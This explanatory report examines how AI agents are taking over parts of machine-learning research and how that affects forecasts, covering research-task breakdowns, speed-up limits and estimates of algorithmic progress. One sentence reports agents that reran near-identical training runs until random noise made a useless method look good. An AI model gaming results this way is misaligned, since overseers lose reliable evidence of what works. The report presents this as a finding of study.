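# Automating machine learning research and its effect on forecasts of AI progress

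## What researchers contribute to machine learning, and what removing them would mean

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn skills from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Nearly all widely used AI systems rely on it, including the language models behind chatbots and coding agents. These systems have improved because developers have used more compute, meaning the amount of calculation that goes into training, running or experimenting on models, and have found better ways to use it.

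Until recently people found nearly all the methods used in machine learning, but this is changing. According to the *Technical primer* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026, AI agents now write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments inside AI companies, and in some projects they propose and test ideas of their own. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. This shift complicates forecasts that extend past trends in AI, because those trends come from a period in which people did the research. Whether they still hold depends on how much of the progress needed people.

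### Training, architecture and hyperparameters

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations containing adjustable numbers called parameters. Large language models have billions of them. The parameters start out random, so the network's output is nonsense at first. Training then repeats a short cycle many times. The training program feeds in a batch of examples, such as passages of text with the next word hidden, and measures how far the network's predictions are from the right answers. This error is called the "loss". The program then calculates which way to adjust each parameter slightly to reduce the loss, makes those changes, and moves on to the next batch.

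The training cycle finds the parameters, but somebody has to choose everything else beforehand. The architecture is the network's structure: its operations, their order, and how they connect. Most language models use attention, an operation that relates each word in a passage to the others. "Sparse" attention saves compute by relating each word to only some of the others. A hyperparameter is a setting that somebody chooses before training, rather than one learned during it. The standard example is the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters. If it is too high, the loss may never settle, and if it is too low, the run wastes compute. The number of layers is both a hyperparameter and part of the architecture, so the two categories overlap.

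No theory predicts well enough how a given choice will turn out, so researchers usually train a model to find out. The choices also interact. The best learning rate, for example, depends on the network size and batch size, so researchers cannot simply settle the choices one at a time. Six settings with five candidate values each make 15,625 combinations, and at an hour per small model, a single machine would need about 21 months to try them all.

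Two training runs with the same settings but different random starting values end with different scores, so a careful researcher repeats runs to find out whether a gain is real. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes AI agents that instead reran near-identical training runs until random variation made a useless method look good.

### What the work consists of

Tuning is only one part of the job. David Owen of the research group Epoch AI interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for about an hour each on what they do all day. As Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, reports, three of them worked or had recently worked at large industry laboratories, and the others came from open-source projects, universities and a start-up. Their accounts fit a loop with four parts:

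- Creating hypotheses: choosing a research direction, then turning it into a plan for particular experiments.
- Designing experiments: writing a first working version, making existing code faster or less hungry for memory, and debugging.
- Running experiments: dividing up the available compute, submitting jobs to a cluster of machines and watching for failures. One interviewee kept track of training jobs in a painstakingly maintained spreadsheet.
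- Analysing results: deciding whether the outcome supports the hypothesis, and working out why the system behaved as it did.

Researchers also read other people's work and talk to colleagues. The parts of their work do not happen in a fixed order. A researcher who is halfway through coding an idea may get a strange result, form a hypothesis about its cause and run a small experiment to test it, all within the larger project.

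The time each step of this loop takes is a poor guide to its importance. Six of the eight researchers interviewed stressed that planning and hypotheses matter enormously, yet their descriptions suggest that these take little dedicated time. All eight described engineering and debugging as slow. In a shorter account of the interviews, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), one researcher recalls spending at least a month on variants of sparse attention, and another estimates that debugging takes perhaps 70% of coding time, counting everything after the first failure. A third mentions training methods that never worked on small models but work now, so trials on small models do not settle every question.

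Eight people invited by the interviewer are a weak basis for percentages, and they spoke in 2024, before coding agents had become part of daily work. Still, the general pattern has held up better than these limits might suggest. All eight expected automation to begin with coding and debugging. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorted the output of the company's own research agents by type of work. Every category grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output.

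*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides the work differently, separating the tasks of research scientists (hypotheses, priorities, the interpretation of unexpected results) from those of research engineers (code, bugs, monitoring, datasets). Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs task by task, is much more detailed. It divides AI research into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

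### Software progress and effective compute

When this work succeeds, it usually produces a method that reaches the same performance with less compute. Software progress is the improvement in AI from better methods and data, and researchers usually state it as the fall in compute needed for a fixed level of performance. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which a benchmark score takes half as much compute this year as last year, so compute efficiency has doubled.

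Effective compute combines this with the growth in compute itself. It is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from software progress. Suppose a developer trains this year's model with twice the compute of last year's, and new methods have meanwhile halved the compute needed for any given result. Then

2 (more compute) × 2 (better methods) = 4.

The new model is about as good as one trained with last year's methods and four times the compute. Usage of the term "effective compute" varies. Toner and colleagues, for example, use it for the compute needed to reach a fixed training loss, which is closer to what this report means by software progress.

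Compute accounts for half of this fourfold rise because it contributed one of the two doublings. Better methods account for the other half, but that half isn't necessarily due to people alone. The methods may have come from a researcher's idea, from an automated search through thousands of settings, or from an idea that nobody could have confirmed without a large budget for experiments.

### Three meanings of the human share

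"Human share" can mean a share of tasks, spending or output, and a laboratory can score low on one and high on another.

Forecasters can measure the share of tasks that people still do by listing everything a research team does and counting the items not yet automated. Epoch AI suggests the fraction of automated tasks as a new trend to extrapolate. The result depends heavily on how finely the list divides the work, though. If coding appears as ten items and "choose a research direction" as one, automating coding changes the fraction a lot. The tasks themselves can also change. AI systems may never need to write summary memos for one another, as Epoch AI notes, and new kinds of work may appear.

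The share of spending is easier to calculate, at least for someone with access to the accounts. Chan and colleagues propose that companies track compute as a percentage of their spending on AI research and development, since a rising figure could signal automation. The remainder is roughly the human share. But the human share can also fall without any automation. If a laboratory that pays its researchers $300 million a year and spends $700 million on compute doubles its compute budget and changes nothing else, the human share falls from 30% to about 18%.

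People's share of output is the part of research progress that would be lost without them. Forecasting requires this measure, but it is the hardest to estimate because no laboratory has removed its researchers to test the effect. Such shares can also add up to more than 100%. A laboratory might discover nothing without researchers and nothing without computers, in which case people and compute would each account for 100% of the output. The question "What percentage of AI progress is due to humans?" may therefore have no single answer, even for someone who knows all the facts.

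The share of research tasks that AI automates can differ greatly from the resulting change in output. In a hypothetical project of ten tasks, each task takes a person ten days. AI takes over nine of them, and a person keeps the tenth, such as choosing what to try next.

| Speed of AI on its nine tasks | Days for the nine tasks | Days for the human task | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a person | 90 | 10 | 100 | 1× |
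| 10 times faster | 9 | 10 | 19 | 5.3× |
| 100 times faster | 0.9 | 10 | 10.9 | 9.2× |
| Instant | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10× |

People do 10% of the tasks in every row, but by the third row their one task takes up 92% of the project's time. Doubling the AI's speed again would save less than half a day, compared with five days from doubling the person's speed.

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If people do a fraction *h* of the work and AI does the rest *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*), which can never exceed 1/*h*. Running many projects side by side does not raise this limit, since each one still needs ten days of somebody's time. Four of Owen's interviewees worried that people would have to inspect the work of an unreliable AI. If inspecting each automated task in the example takes a day, people spend 19 days per project and the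 maximum speedup drops from 10 to 5.3.

The example assumes that the human part stays fixed, but it could shrink. A laboratory with plenty of compute might choose ideas less carefully and test more of them. How well that works is an empirical question, and depends on how easily experiment compute (the compute spent on testing research ideas) replaces labour. The human part could also grow. Toner and colleagues describe an "expanding pie", in which researchers keep finding that further progress needs contributions AI cannot yet make.

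Something like this example is already happening at OpenAI. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, so people supplied about a quarter of the total hours. People still chose the priorities and decided which results to pursue. The company expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects those tasks to become the important bottlenecks.

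### Three meanings of removing the human bottleneck

Claims that AI will "remove the human bottleneck" are just as loose, and here too three different things can be meant.

The most modest form of automation is search and tuning. People choose the question, the options and the score to maximise, and a program tests the options. Researchers call this AutoML when it covers well-defined steps such as selecting a model or tuning hyperparameters, and neural architecture search when the program chooses the structure of the network. An AI agent that edits training code to raise a fixed score is doing the same thing with much more freedom. Owen and Bye distinguish this from running a whole research project, in which the agent must also come up with the idea and interpret the results. Agents can already optimise a set score, but when Epoch AI asked two leading models in 2026 to invent a new training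 technique, the better one achieved at most 15% of the gain reported in a human-authored paper, after adjusting for its slower training.

Automating all research labour is a far larger step, because it includes choosing the questions and judging the answers. AISI notes that people often call full automation, with no human intervention, recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI does the work of building its successors. The term does not specify how much compute these systems have, so a forecaster who overlooks this may assume that the number of experiments grows with the number of AI systems designing them.

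The third meaning is automating labour while experiment compute stays fixed. However many AI systems did the research, they would have to share the same machines. In an interview study from the research organisation Forethought, *Could advanced AI accelerate the pace of AI progress*, human AI researchers expected compute for experiments to be a likely bottleneck even if AI labour were abundant. They estimated that overall progress would be 2 to 20 times faster, but stressed how unsure they were.

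"Removing a human bottleneck" could describe changes with very different effects. As an example with invented numbers, add 30 days of waiting for experiments to the ten-task project, for a total of 130 days, and suppose for simplicity that AI does its own tasks instantly. If tuning is one of the ten tasks, automating it shortens the project to 120 days, a speed-up of 1.1 times. Automating all ten tasks with the same machines leaves the 30 days of waiting, a speed-up of 4.3 times. If the project also gets ten times the experiment compute, and the runs divide evenly over the extra machines, it takes 3 days, a speed-up of 43 times.

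Even the 30 days are not a strict minimum. The researchers in the Forethought study thought that AI labour could get significantly more out of limited compute by designing better experiments, running them at smaller scale or favouring improvements that need no large runs. Discovery could therefore speed up even if compute stayed fixed.

### The order of a forecast

A forecaster accounting for the human limit has to work in a certain order, because later steps use the results of earlier ones.

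1. Measure how fast software has improved, as the fall in compute needed for a fixed performance.
2. Attribute that improvement to its sources, such as architecture, tuning and data, and find out how much automated search has already contributed.
3. Separate research labour from experiment compute, and estimate how far more of one makes up for less of the other.
4. Test which research tasks AI can do unaided.
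5. Measure what is happening inside laboratories: how much of the work people still do, and whether progress as a whole has sped up or only the writing of code.
6. Model the feedback from better AI to faster AI research.
7. Run the forecast with the human limit and again without it, stating each time which kind of removal the second run assumes.

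## Measuring how fast AI software improves

To calculate the rate of software progress, researchers need the training compute, capability and release date of many models. Release dates are easy to find, but companies often keep their training compute secret, and most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, which makes it hard to compare new models with old ones.

Researchers publish the result either as a halving time or as a yearly factor. If the compute needed for a fixed performance halves every *T* months, then over a year it falls by a factor of

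2^(12/*T*).

A halving time of 8 months gives 2^1.5, or about 2.8× a year. Six months gives 4×, and two months gives 64×.

### Fitting a scaling law with a time term

Most later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, all on a few standard collections of text, and used the loss on that text as the measure of performance. They began with a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trained on, and added the passage of time:

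*L* = (*A* / *N*^*α*) · e^(−*a*·*t*) + (*B* / *D*^*β*) · e^(−*b*·*t*)

Here *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters, *D* the amount of training text and *t* the number of years since a reference date. The other letters are constants estimated by fitting the equation to data. The first term is the error from the network being too small, and the second is the error from too little text. Adding parameters or text reduces these errors. A model from a later year also has a lower loss at the same *N* and *D*, and this difference is attributed to better methods.

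The constants give two doubling times. A year of progress is worth a certain increase in parameters, which doubles every *T_N* = (*α*/*a*) · ln 2 years, and a certain increase in data, which doubles every *T_D* = (*β*/*b*) · ln 2 years. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so the two growth rates add up:

1/*T_C* = 1/*T_N* + 1/*T_D*

If better methods had the same effect as doubling parameters every 24 months and data every 12 months, they would have the same effect as doubling compute every 8 months.

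The actual fit gave 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), or 2.7× a year (1.8× to 6.3×). This was one of about 90 versions of the equation that Ho and colleagues tried. When they pooled the ten that best predicted models left out of the fit, the median fell only slightly, to 7.8 months, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, or 1.6× to 256× a year. A good deal of the uncertainty therefore comes from the choice of equation.

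Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies that better methods improved performance as much as using about 22,000 times more compute would have. Ho and colleagues warned that no comparison in the dataset shows a gain that large. They also estimated that larger models and datasets explained 60–95% of the improvement in performance, and better algorithms only 5–40%.

Another weakness of the time term is that it treats all laboratories as equally good on any given date. If the laboratories with the best methods also buy the most compute, the fit attributes to compute some of the progress that came from methods, and the estimated rate is too low. If weaker laboratories use extra compute to make up for poor methods, the estimate is too high. The paper's first author, Anson Ho of Epoch AI, returned to this problem in *The Least Understood Driver of AI* (2026). He reports an argument by the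 researcher Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the published one, and calls it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

### Comparing models of equal capability

A simpler method measures the rate of progress without the equation. The forecaster picks a level of capability, finds the models that had reached it with the least training compute by each date, and takes the slope of a line drawn through them.

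These lines are usually fitted to only a handful of points, so a few unusual models can badly distort them. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two points implies that the compute needed for the same performance falls by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, each year. Comparisons over longer periods are more reliable. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Anson Ho cites an analysis that derives a rate of 2–5× a year from these and other GPT models.

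### Merging benchmarks into an index

A longer-lasting measure of capability would help with both methods, and the Epoch Capabilities Index is an attempt at one. It borrows from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out the approach on 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Each model gets one number for capability, *C*. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *s*, and these predict every score:

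expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*·(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability near that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI and WeirdML, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has the steeper slope, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

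The fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. This works because different models were tested on some of the same benchmarks. If an old model was tested on benchmarks 1 and 2 and a new model on benchmarks 2 and 3, their scores on benchmark 2 allow the two to be compared, even though the old model would have scored zero on benchmark 3. The current version includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Epoch AI then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

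According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This rise doesn't measure software progress alone, because the training compute of frontier language models was also growing, by about 5× a year.

To separate the two, Ho, Denain and colleagues assumed that capability follows

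*C* = *k* · ln(compute) + *b*,

where *k* is the gain from more compute and *b* is the quality of the software. They estimated *k* from families of models that a developer had trained in several sizes with the same recipe, so that differences within a family came from compute alone. Averaged over three of Meta's Llama families, *k* was 0.168 on the paper's own scale. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The same rise from compute alone would have taken e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times more compute each year.

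That factor of 6 depends on only twelve Llama models. The first two families alone gave 5× and 4×. Llama 3.1 gave 20× because its scores rose less with compute, so the formula attributed more of the improvement to software. Ho, Denain and colleagues could not account for the difference and trusted the Llama 3.1 figure less. With the uncertainty in each family included, the range was 1–50× a year. As a check, they drew lines through models with equal index scores and got a median of 10× and a range of 2–400×.

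A single index score also doesn't show differences in what developers aim for. For example, Claude models did better than the index predicted on a software engineering benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

### Current rates at the frontier and for followers

The 2024 estimate is out of date because its data end before reasoning models appeared, but several newer figures are close to it. In 2025, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated the rate at 3× a year, with an interval from 2× to 40×, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed about 4×.

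*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also estimated a gain of about 3× a year, but in the cost of running models instead of training them. It found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by 5–10× a year. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, the researchers looked only at open models, where competition between sellers distorts prices less, and divided out the falling price of hardware. This gave 3.2× for one benchmark of graduate-level science questions, with a 90% interval from 1.5× to 6.8×, according to Tadepalli's review of such estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

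The estimates are much higher for developers who are catching up. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, drew lines through models from 2023 to 2025, measuring capability by an average of ten benchmarks. The median slope was 16× a year, and an average that gave more weight to the better-supported lines was about 60×. One line had a slope of 30,000× because it began with Grok 3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute. Critics suspected that the whole result came from a few inefficient models like Grok 3, but when Scher removed the two most suspected models, the average fell only to 44× and the median stayed at 16×.

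| Source | What it measures | Yearly factor | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a fixed loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Training compute, mostly before post-training | 3× | 2–40× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open models, hardware removed | 3× | 1.5–6.8× (one benchmark) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Training compute for a fixed index score | 6× | 1–50× |
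| Anson Ho | All training compute, personal best guess | 10× | 2–50× |
| Scher | Training compute for catching up, personal best guess | 20× | 2–200× |

Scher's distinction explains part of this spread. The catch-up rate is how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing result falls, which anyone with good compute estimates can observe. The frontier rate is how much improved methods add to the performance of the best models, beyond the gains from extra compute. Observing it directly would require training a model with old methods and today's compute, which would be very expensive and produce a bad model. Researchers instead estimate it using scaling laws or model families.

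Unlike leaders, followers know that the goal is achievable, and often know roughly how to achieve it. They can also train on a better model's output, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's capability with about 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, and distillation would not have helped anyone build the first BERT. But catch-up may not always be faster than progress at the frontier. If extra compute brings smaller and smaller gains there, as Scher notes, a better method could replace an enormous amount of it.

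A newer model may also need less compute for training because it uses more when people run it. Scher compared two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-72B and the reasoning model Qwen3-30B-A3B. The second came out seven and a half months later and beat the first with about a tenth of the training compute. But it writes so much more text before answering that it costs more to run.

The frontier rate is the relevant one for predicting when AI research will speed up, while the catch-up rate is more useful for predicting how soon a dangerous capability will spread.

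### Gains that the measurements misplace

All the training estimates in the table assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but some methods don't. Suppose a new architecture is 5 times as efficient as the old one in small training runs and 50 times as efficient in runs a thousand times larger. A developer adopts it for small runs, then invents nothing for seven years but buys enough chips to make its runs a thousand times larger. Measured against the old architecture, efficiency has risen tenfold, or nearly 1.4× a year. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes how a forecaster can mistake this gain for a steady flow of new methods.

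Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that two changes whose benefits depend on scale account for most of the measured gain. Ho and colleagues had tested equations that allow for such changes, and these fitted the historical data almost as well as their preferred equation, so the data cannot settle whether the gains depended on scale. This matters a great deal for a forecast in which compute stops growing, because gains that came from scale would stop too.

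Measures based on text prediction also miss a lot of progress. Training a model on better mathematics problems raises its mathematics scores but hardly improves its loss on Wikipedia articles. These measures also largely miss gains from post-training, the later phase in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason. Anson Ho lists an estimate that early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Too few companies publish their post-training compute for anyone to work out a trend.

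Better data may account for the larger part of software progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a 10× gain in efficiency each year would have added up to a million-fold gain. Anson Ho doubts that the differences between their algorithms could explain that much. Over the same period, developers also replaced raw web pages with carefully filtered text and examples written by other models. Ho isn't sure that data and scale together explain a million-fold gain either.

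Benchmarks, by contrast, make progress look too fast. Developers tune their models to well-known tests, and test questions leak into training data. Newer benchmarks also favour newer models. For example, hardly anyone trained models to use software tools in 2023, so a 2023 model does badly on tests of tool use for reasons that have little to do with efficiency. Anson Ho thinks this calls for only slightly more scepticism, since models carry some of their skill over to other tasks.

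### Byrnes's challenge to the headline rates

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that three figures close to 3 or 4× a year measure different things and agree only by coincidence. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who says he has no experience of training language models, estimates that the core learning methods have improved in efficiency by a factor of less than 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. His estimate excludes the transformer (the architecture behind nearly all current language models) and a later correction to how developers balance model size against data.

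Byrnes attributes Ho and colleagues' 8-month halving time mostly to the scale effect. Amodei's 4× a year would compound to 16,000× over seven years, which Byrnes finds implausible. He suspects that the figure counts some gains twice. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% of their capacity, buys more of them, and drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. If its engineers then get back to 60%, the company might count that as a 1.5× gain from better methods, but anyone who has already counted the extra chips at 60% would be counting it twice. Byrnes accepts the third figure, from *The Price of Progress*, but thinks that distillation explains most of it.

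As a check he looks at nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests how the factor of 600 might break down:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning methods) × 2.5 (engineering for particular machines) × 8 (better data) = 600

Excluding hardware gains, software improved 100-fold in seven years, or about 1.9× a year. The individual factors are guesses, so this shows only that his account is possible.

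A commenter who co-wrote *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* pointed out that both that paper and the one by Ho and colleagues stop in mid-2023, so they do not cover several important later methods. Byrnes had already raised his estimate from 3–5× to 10× after readers listed techniques he had missed. Others noted that Amodei was guessing at the current rate and had not claimed 4× for every year since 2018. Byrnes reworded the passage but doubts that progress was much slower in 2020, when there were more easy improvements left to find.

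A more technical reply defends the 2024 method. Its dataset contains many models from after 2018, of different sizes and dates. If AI methods had not improved over that period, a 2022 model would do no better than a 2019 model with the same compute, and the fit should show this. That is right in principle, but compute and release date were so closely correlated that their effects are hard to separate, as the commenter who made the argument also conceded.

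Anson Ho largely accepts the argument about scale but doesn't consider it a full explanation. The supporting experiments were small, and applying their results to large models means extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. Capabilities also rose in the year before he wrote, even though training compute didn't grow much. Better data can explain that rise, while the scale effect cannot.

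Much of the disagreement is about what to count as software progress. Byrnes doesn't deny that models have become far better for the same compute, but he counts data and reasoning training separately. A forecaster who defines software progress as better methods and better data has to add them back in. His critique is a good reason not to read 3× a year as the pace at which researchers invent better learning algorithms. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach later estimated that pace at about 1.6× a year, with data and model size held fixed. Total software progress, including data and reasoning training, could still be 3× or 10× a year.

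### Choosing a rate for a forecast

Tadepalli, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, needed a rate of software improvement for a model of whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of people and machines. Tadepalli gave half the weight to the estimate from *The Price of Progress*, because the number of AI researchers that the machines can run depends on the cost of running models. Tadepalli gave a sixth to each of three estimates from training: Ho and colleagues' rate, a similar one for image recognition, and a very low one of about 1.1× a year that counts only gains independent of scale. The pooled rate is 2.5× a year, with a range from 1.5× to 7.5×.

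Tadepalli then tested how much each input mattered. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the acceleration sustains itself, compared with 24% for knowing all five other inputs together. Differences in this rate compound, so after three years efficiency would be about 16 times higher at 2.5× a year and 1,000 times higher at 10× a year.

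## Estimating how much architecture design and tuning contributed to past gains

Anyone forecasting the effects of automation needs to know which kinds of work produced past software progress, because a program can tune settings far more easily than it can invent an architecture. The overall rate of progress doesn't show this, so researchers have tried to estimate each kind's contribution by removing innovations from modern models, tuning old designs as carefully as new ones, and asking people in the field how much progress they would have expected with less effort.

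### Removing innovations from a modern model

In an ablation experiment, researchers put an older component back into a modern system and measure how much worse the system performs. They can express this difference in terms of compute. If the model with the old component needs 1.5 times as much compute to reach the same loss, the new component has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 1.5×.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by a team at MIT, ran such experiments to look for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' trend implies. The team tested variants of a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They retuned the learning rate for each variant and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

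| Change | What it affects | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each operation, not after | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent | How each training step changes the parameters | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | How the network represents word order | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | The non-linear function inside each layer | 1.17× |
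| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | A simpler way of normalising | 1.09× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | How the learning rate changes during training | under 1.05× |

All of these gains are below 2×, and multiplying them exaggerates their joint effect. When the team reverted four components at once (normalisation, position encoding, SwiGLU and the schedule), the old-style transformer needed only 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one, although the separate gains multiply to 3.55. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. The 1.33 figure is uncertain. It comes from curves fitted to many training runs, and a comparison of individual runs gave 2.7.

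Going back to an LSTM, a type of network that reads text one word at a time and was a standard choice before transformers, raised the factor to 7.9×. For three changes that are hard to test in small models, published estimates are 2× for mixture-of-experts networks (which use only some of their parameters for each word), 3× for better data and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into units. Multiplying all four factors gives about 76×, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

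### Gains that grow with compute

The MIT team's explanation for most of the gap is that some innovations are worth more in larger training runs. To test this, the researchers trained LSTMs and transformers of up to 29 million parameters and fitted a curve to the best loss *L* at each level of compute *C*:

*L* − 1.9 = *A* · *C*^(−*α*)

The 1.9 is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent *α* determines how quickly extra compute reduces the rest. It was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer, so ten times more compute cut the reducible loss by about 14% for the LSTM and 19% for the transformer. The LSTM therefore falls further behind as compute grows. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, 29 times as much to reach 4.4, and, by extrapolation, about 77 times as much at the compute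 levels of 2017. The old-style transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one, which suggests that the refinements since 2017 help by a similar factor at every scale.

The team's other scale-dependent innovation is a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. Under a rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, a developer with 1,000 times more compute would make the model about 155 times larger but use only 6.5 times more text. In 2022 the paper that introduced the Chinchilla model found that both should grow equally, by about 32 times each. Later work traced the earlier mistake to small test models, a parameter count that left out part of the model, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

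Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023 gives the following breakdown, in which the shares are shares of the total number of doublings in efficiency:

| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 compute | Share |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352× | 72% |
| From the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 16% |
| Later refinements and mixture-of-experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total (from unrounded factors) | 3,360× | 100% |

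This leaves a factor of only 6.5 to reach the 22,000×, which better data or many small innovations could explain. But the total is very sensitive to the extrapolation. Changing the difference between the two exponents by up to a quarter, while keeping the curves matched to the measurements at the small end, gives totals from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in every version.

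In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divide innovations along the same line. They call an innovation compute-independent if it brings similar gains at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps little or even hurts at low compute but helps a lot at high compute. From published results, they estimate that the transformer, which they class as compute-dependent, brought a gain of 20–50×. In their own experiments with small language models, the compute-independent innovations together brought a gain of up to 3.5×. The compute-dependent ones made the smallest models worse and made little difference to somewhat larger ones.

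The classification isn't always clear. Sanderson's team puts mixture-of-experts in the compute-dependent group, with a gain of about 7×, while the MIT team treats the gain as a constant 2×. Neither team measured how the gain from mixture-of-experts changes with scale.

The transformer's 72% share reflects growth in compute as well as human design work, so a forecast can't attribute all of it to design. Eight people wrote the paper that introduced the transformer in 2017. Its advantage over the LSTM then kept growing because developers bought more compute, with no need to reinvent it. That growth would end if compute stopped growing. In the MIT team's breakdown, innovations whose benefits don't depend on the amount of compute account for only about a tenth of the total.

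Scale also affects who can find such innovations. A compute-dependent idea may look useless in a small experiment, so a researcher with a small budget could easily discard it. An AI system testing thousands of ideas on small models would have the same problem.

### Giving old designs the same tuning

Ablations measure how much a component contributes to a modern system, but researchers who propose a new design usually claim that it is better than an older one. They have typically spent months tuning their own design and much less time tuning the older one, so a fair comparison would need to tune both equally.

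Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, did this for the generation of models before transformers. They compared the LSTM, which dates from 1997, with two designs from 2016: the recurrent highway network and a network cell that came out of an automated search. An automatic tuner adjusted the learning rate and five or six other settings for each design, and needed about 1,500 trials in a typical case. The measure was perplexity, roughly the number of words among which the model is still undecided at each step, so lower is better. The results on Penn Treebank, a small collection of text, were:

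| Design | Earlier published result | After equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Cell from automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The models had between 24 and 28 million parameters. The LSTM, the oldest of the three designs, moved from last place to first. Melis and his co-authors considered a difference of 1.0 reliable, so the LSTM's lead was real but small. They suspected that the highway network improved least because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly than anyone had tuned the LSTM.

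A second dataset, Wikitext-2, gives a cleaner measure of the effect of tuning alone. A one-layer LSTM had a perplexity of 76.3 with the settings from Penn Treebank and 65.9 with settings tuned for Wikitext-2. That difference is larger than the gap between the tuned LSTM and either of the newer architectures.

Modern training remains just as sensitive to its settings. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 520 million parameters, changing one setting of the AdamW optimizer at a time. The starting configuration reached a loss of 3.264. Of 19 variations, 14 ended between 3.263 and 3.367. The other five ended above 7, meaning the model had hardly learned anything. Either doubling the learning rate or halving the warm-up period was enough to cause this.

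Even the mild errors can distort comparisons between optimizers. Switching off weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters from growing too large, raised the loss to 3.303. Making up that difference would take about 35% more compute on the MIT team's transformer curve, though the conversion is rough because the curve comes from much smaller models. A new optimizer with no advantage could therefore appear 1.35 times as efficient as AdamW if its inventors forgot weight decay in the baseline. That apparent gain is larger than the 1.17× gain from SwiGLU in the ablations above.

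### Using one recipe for every design

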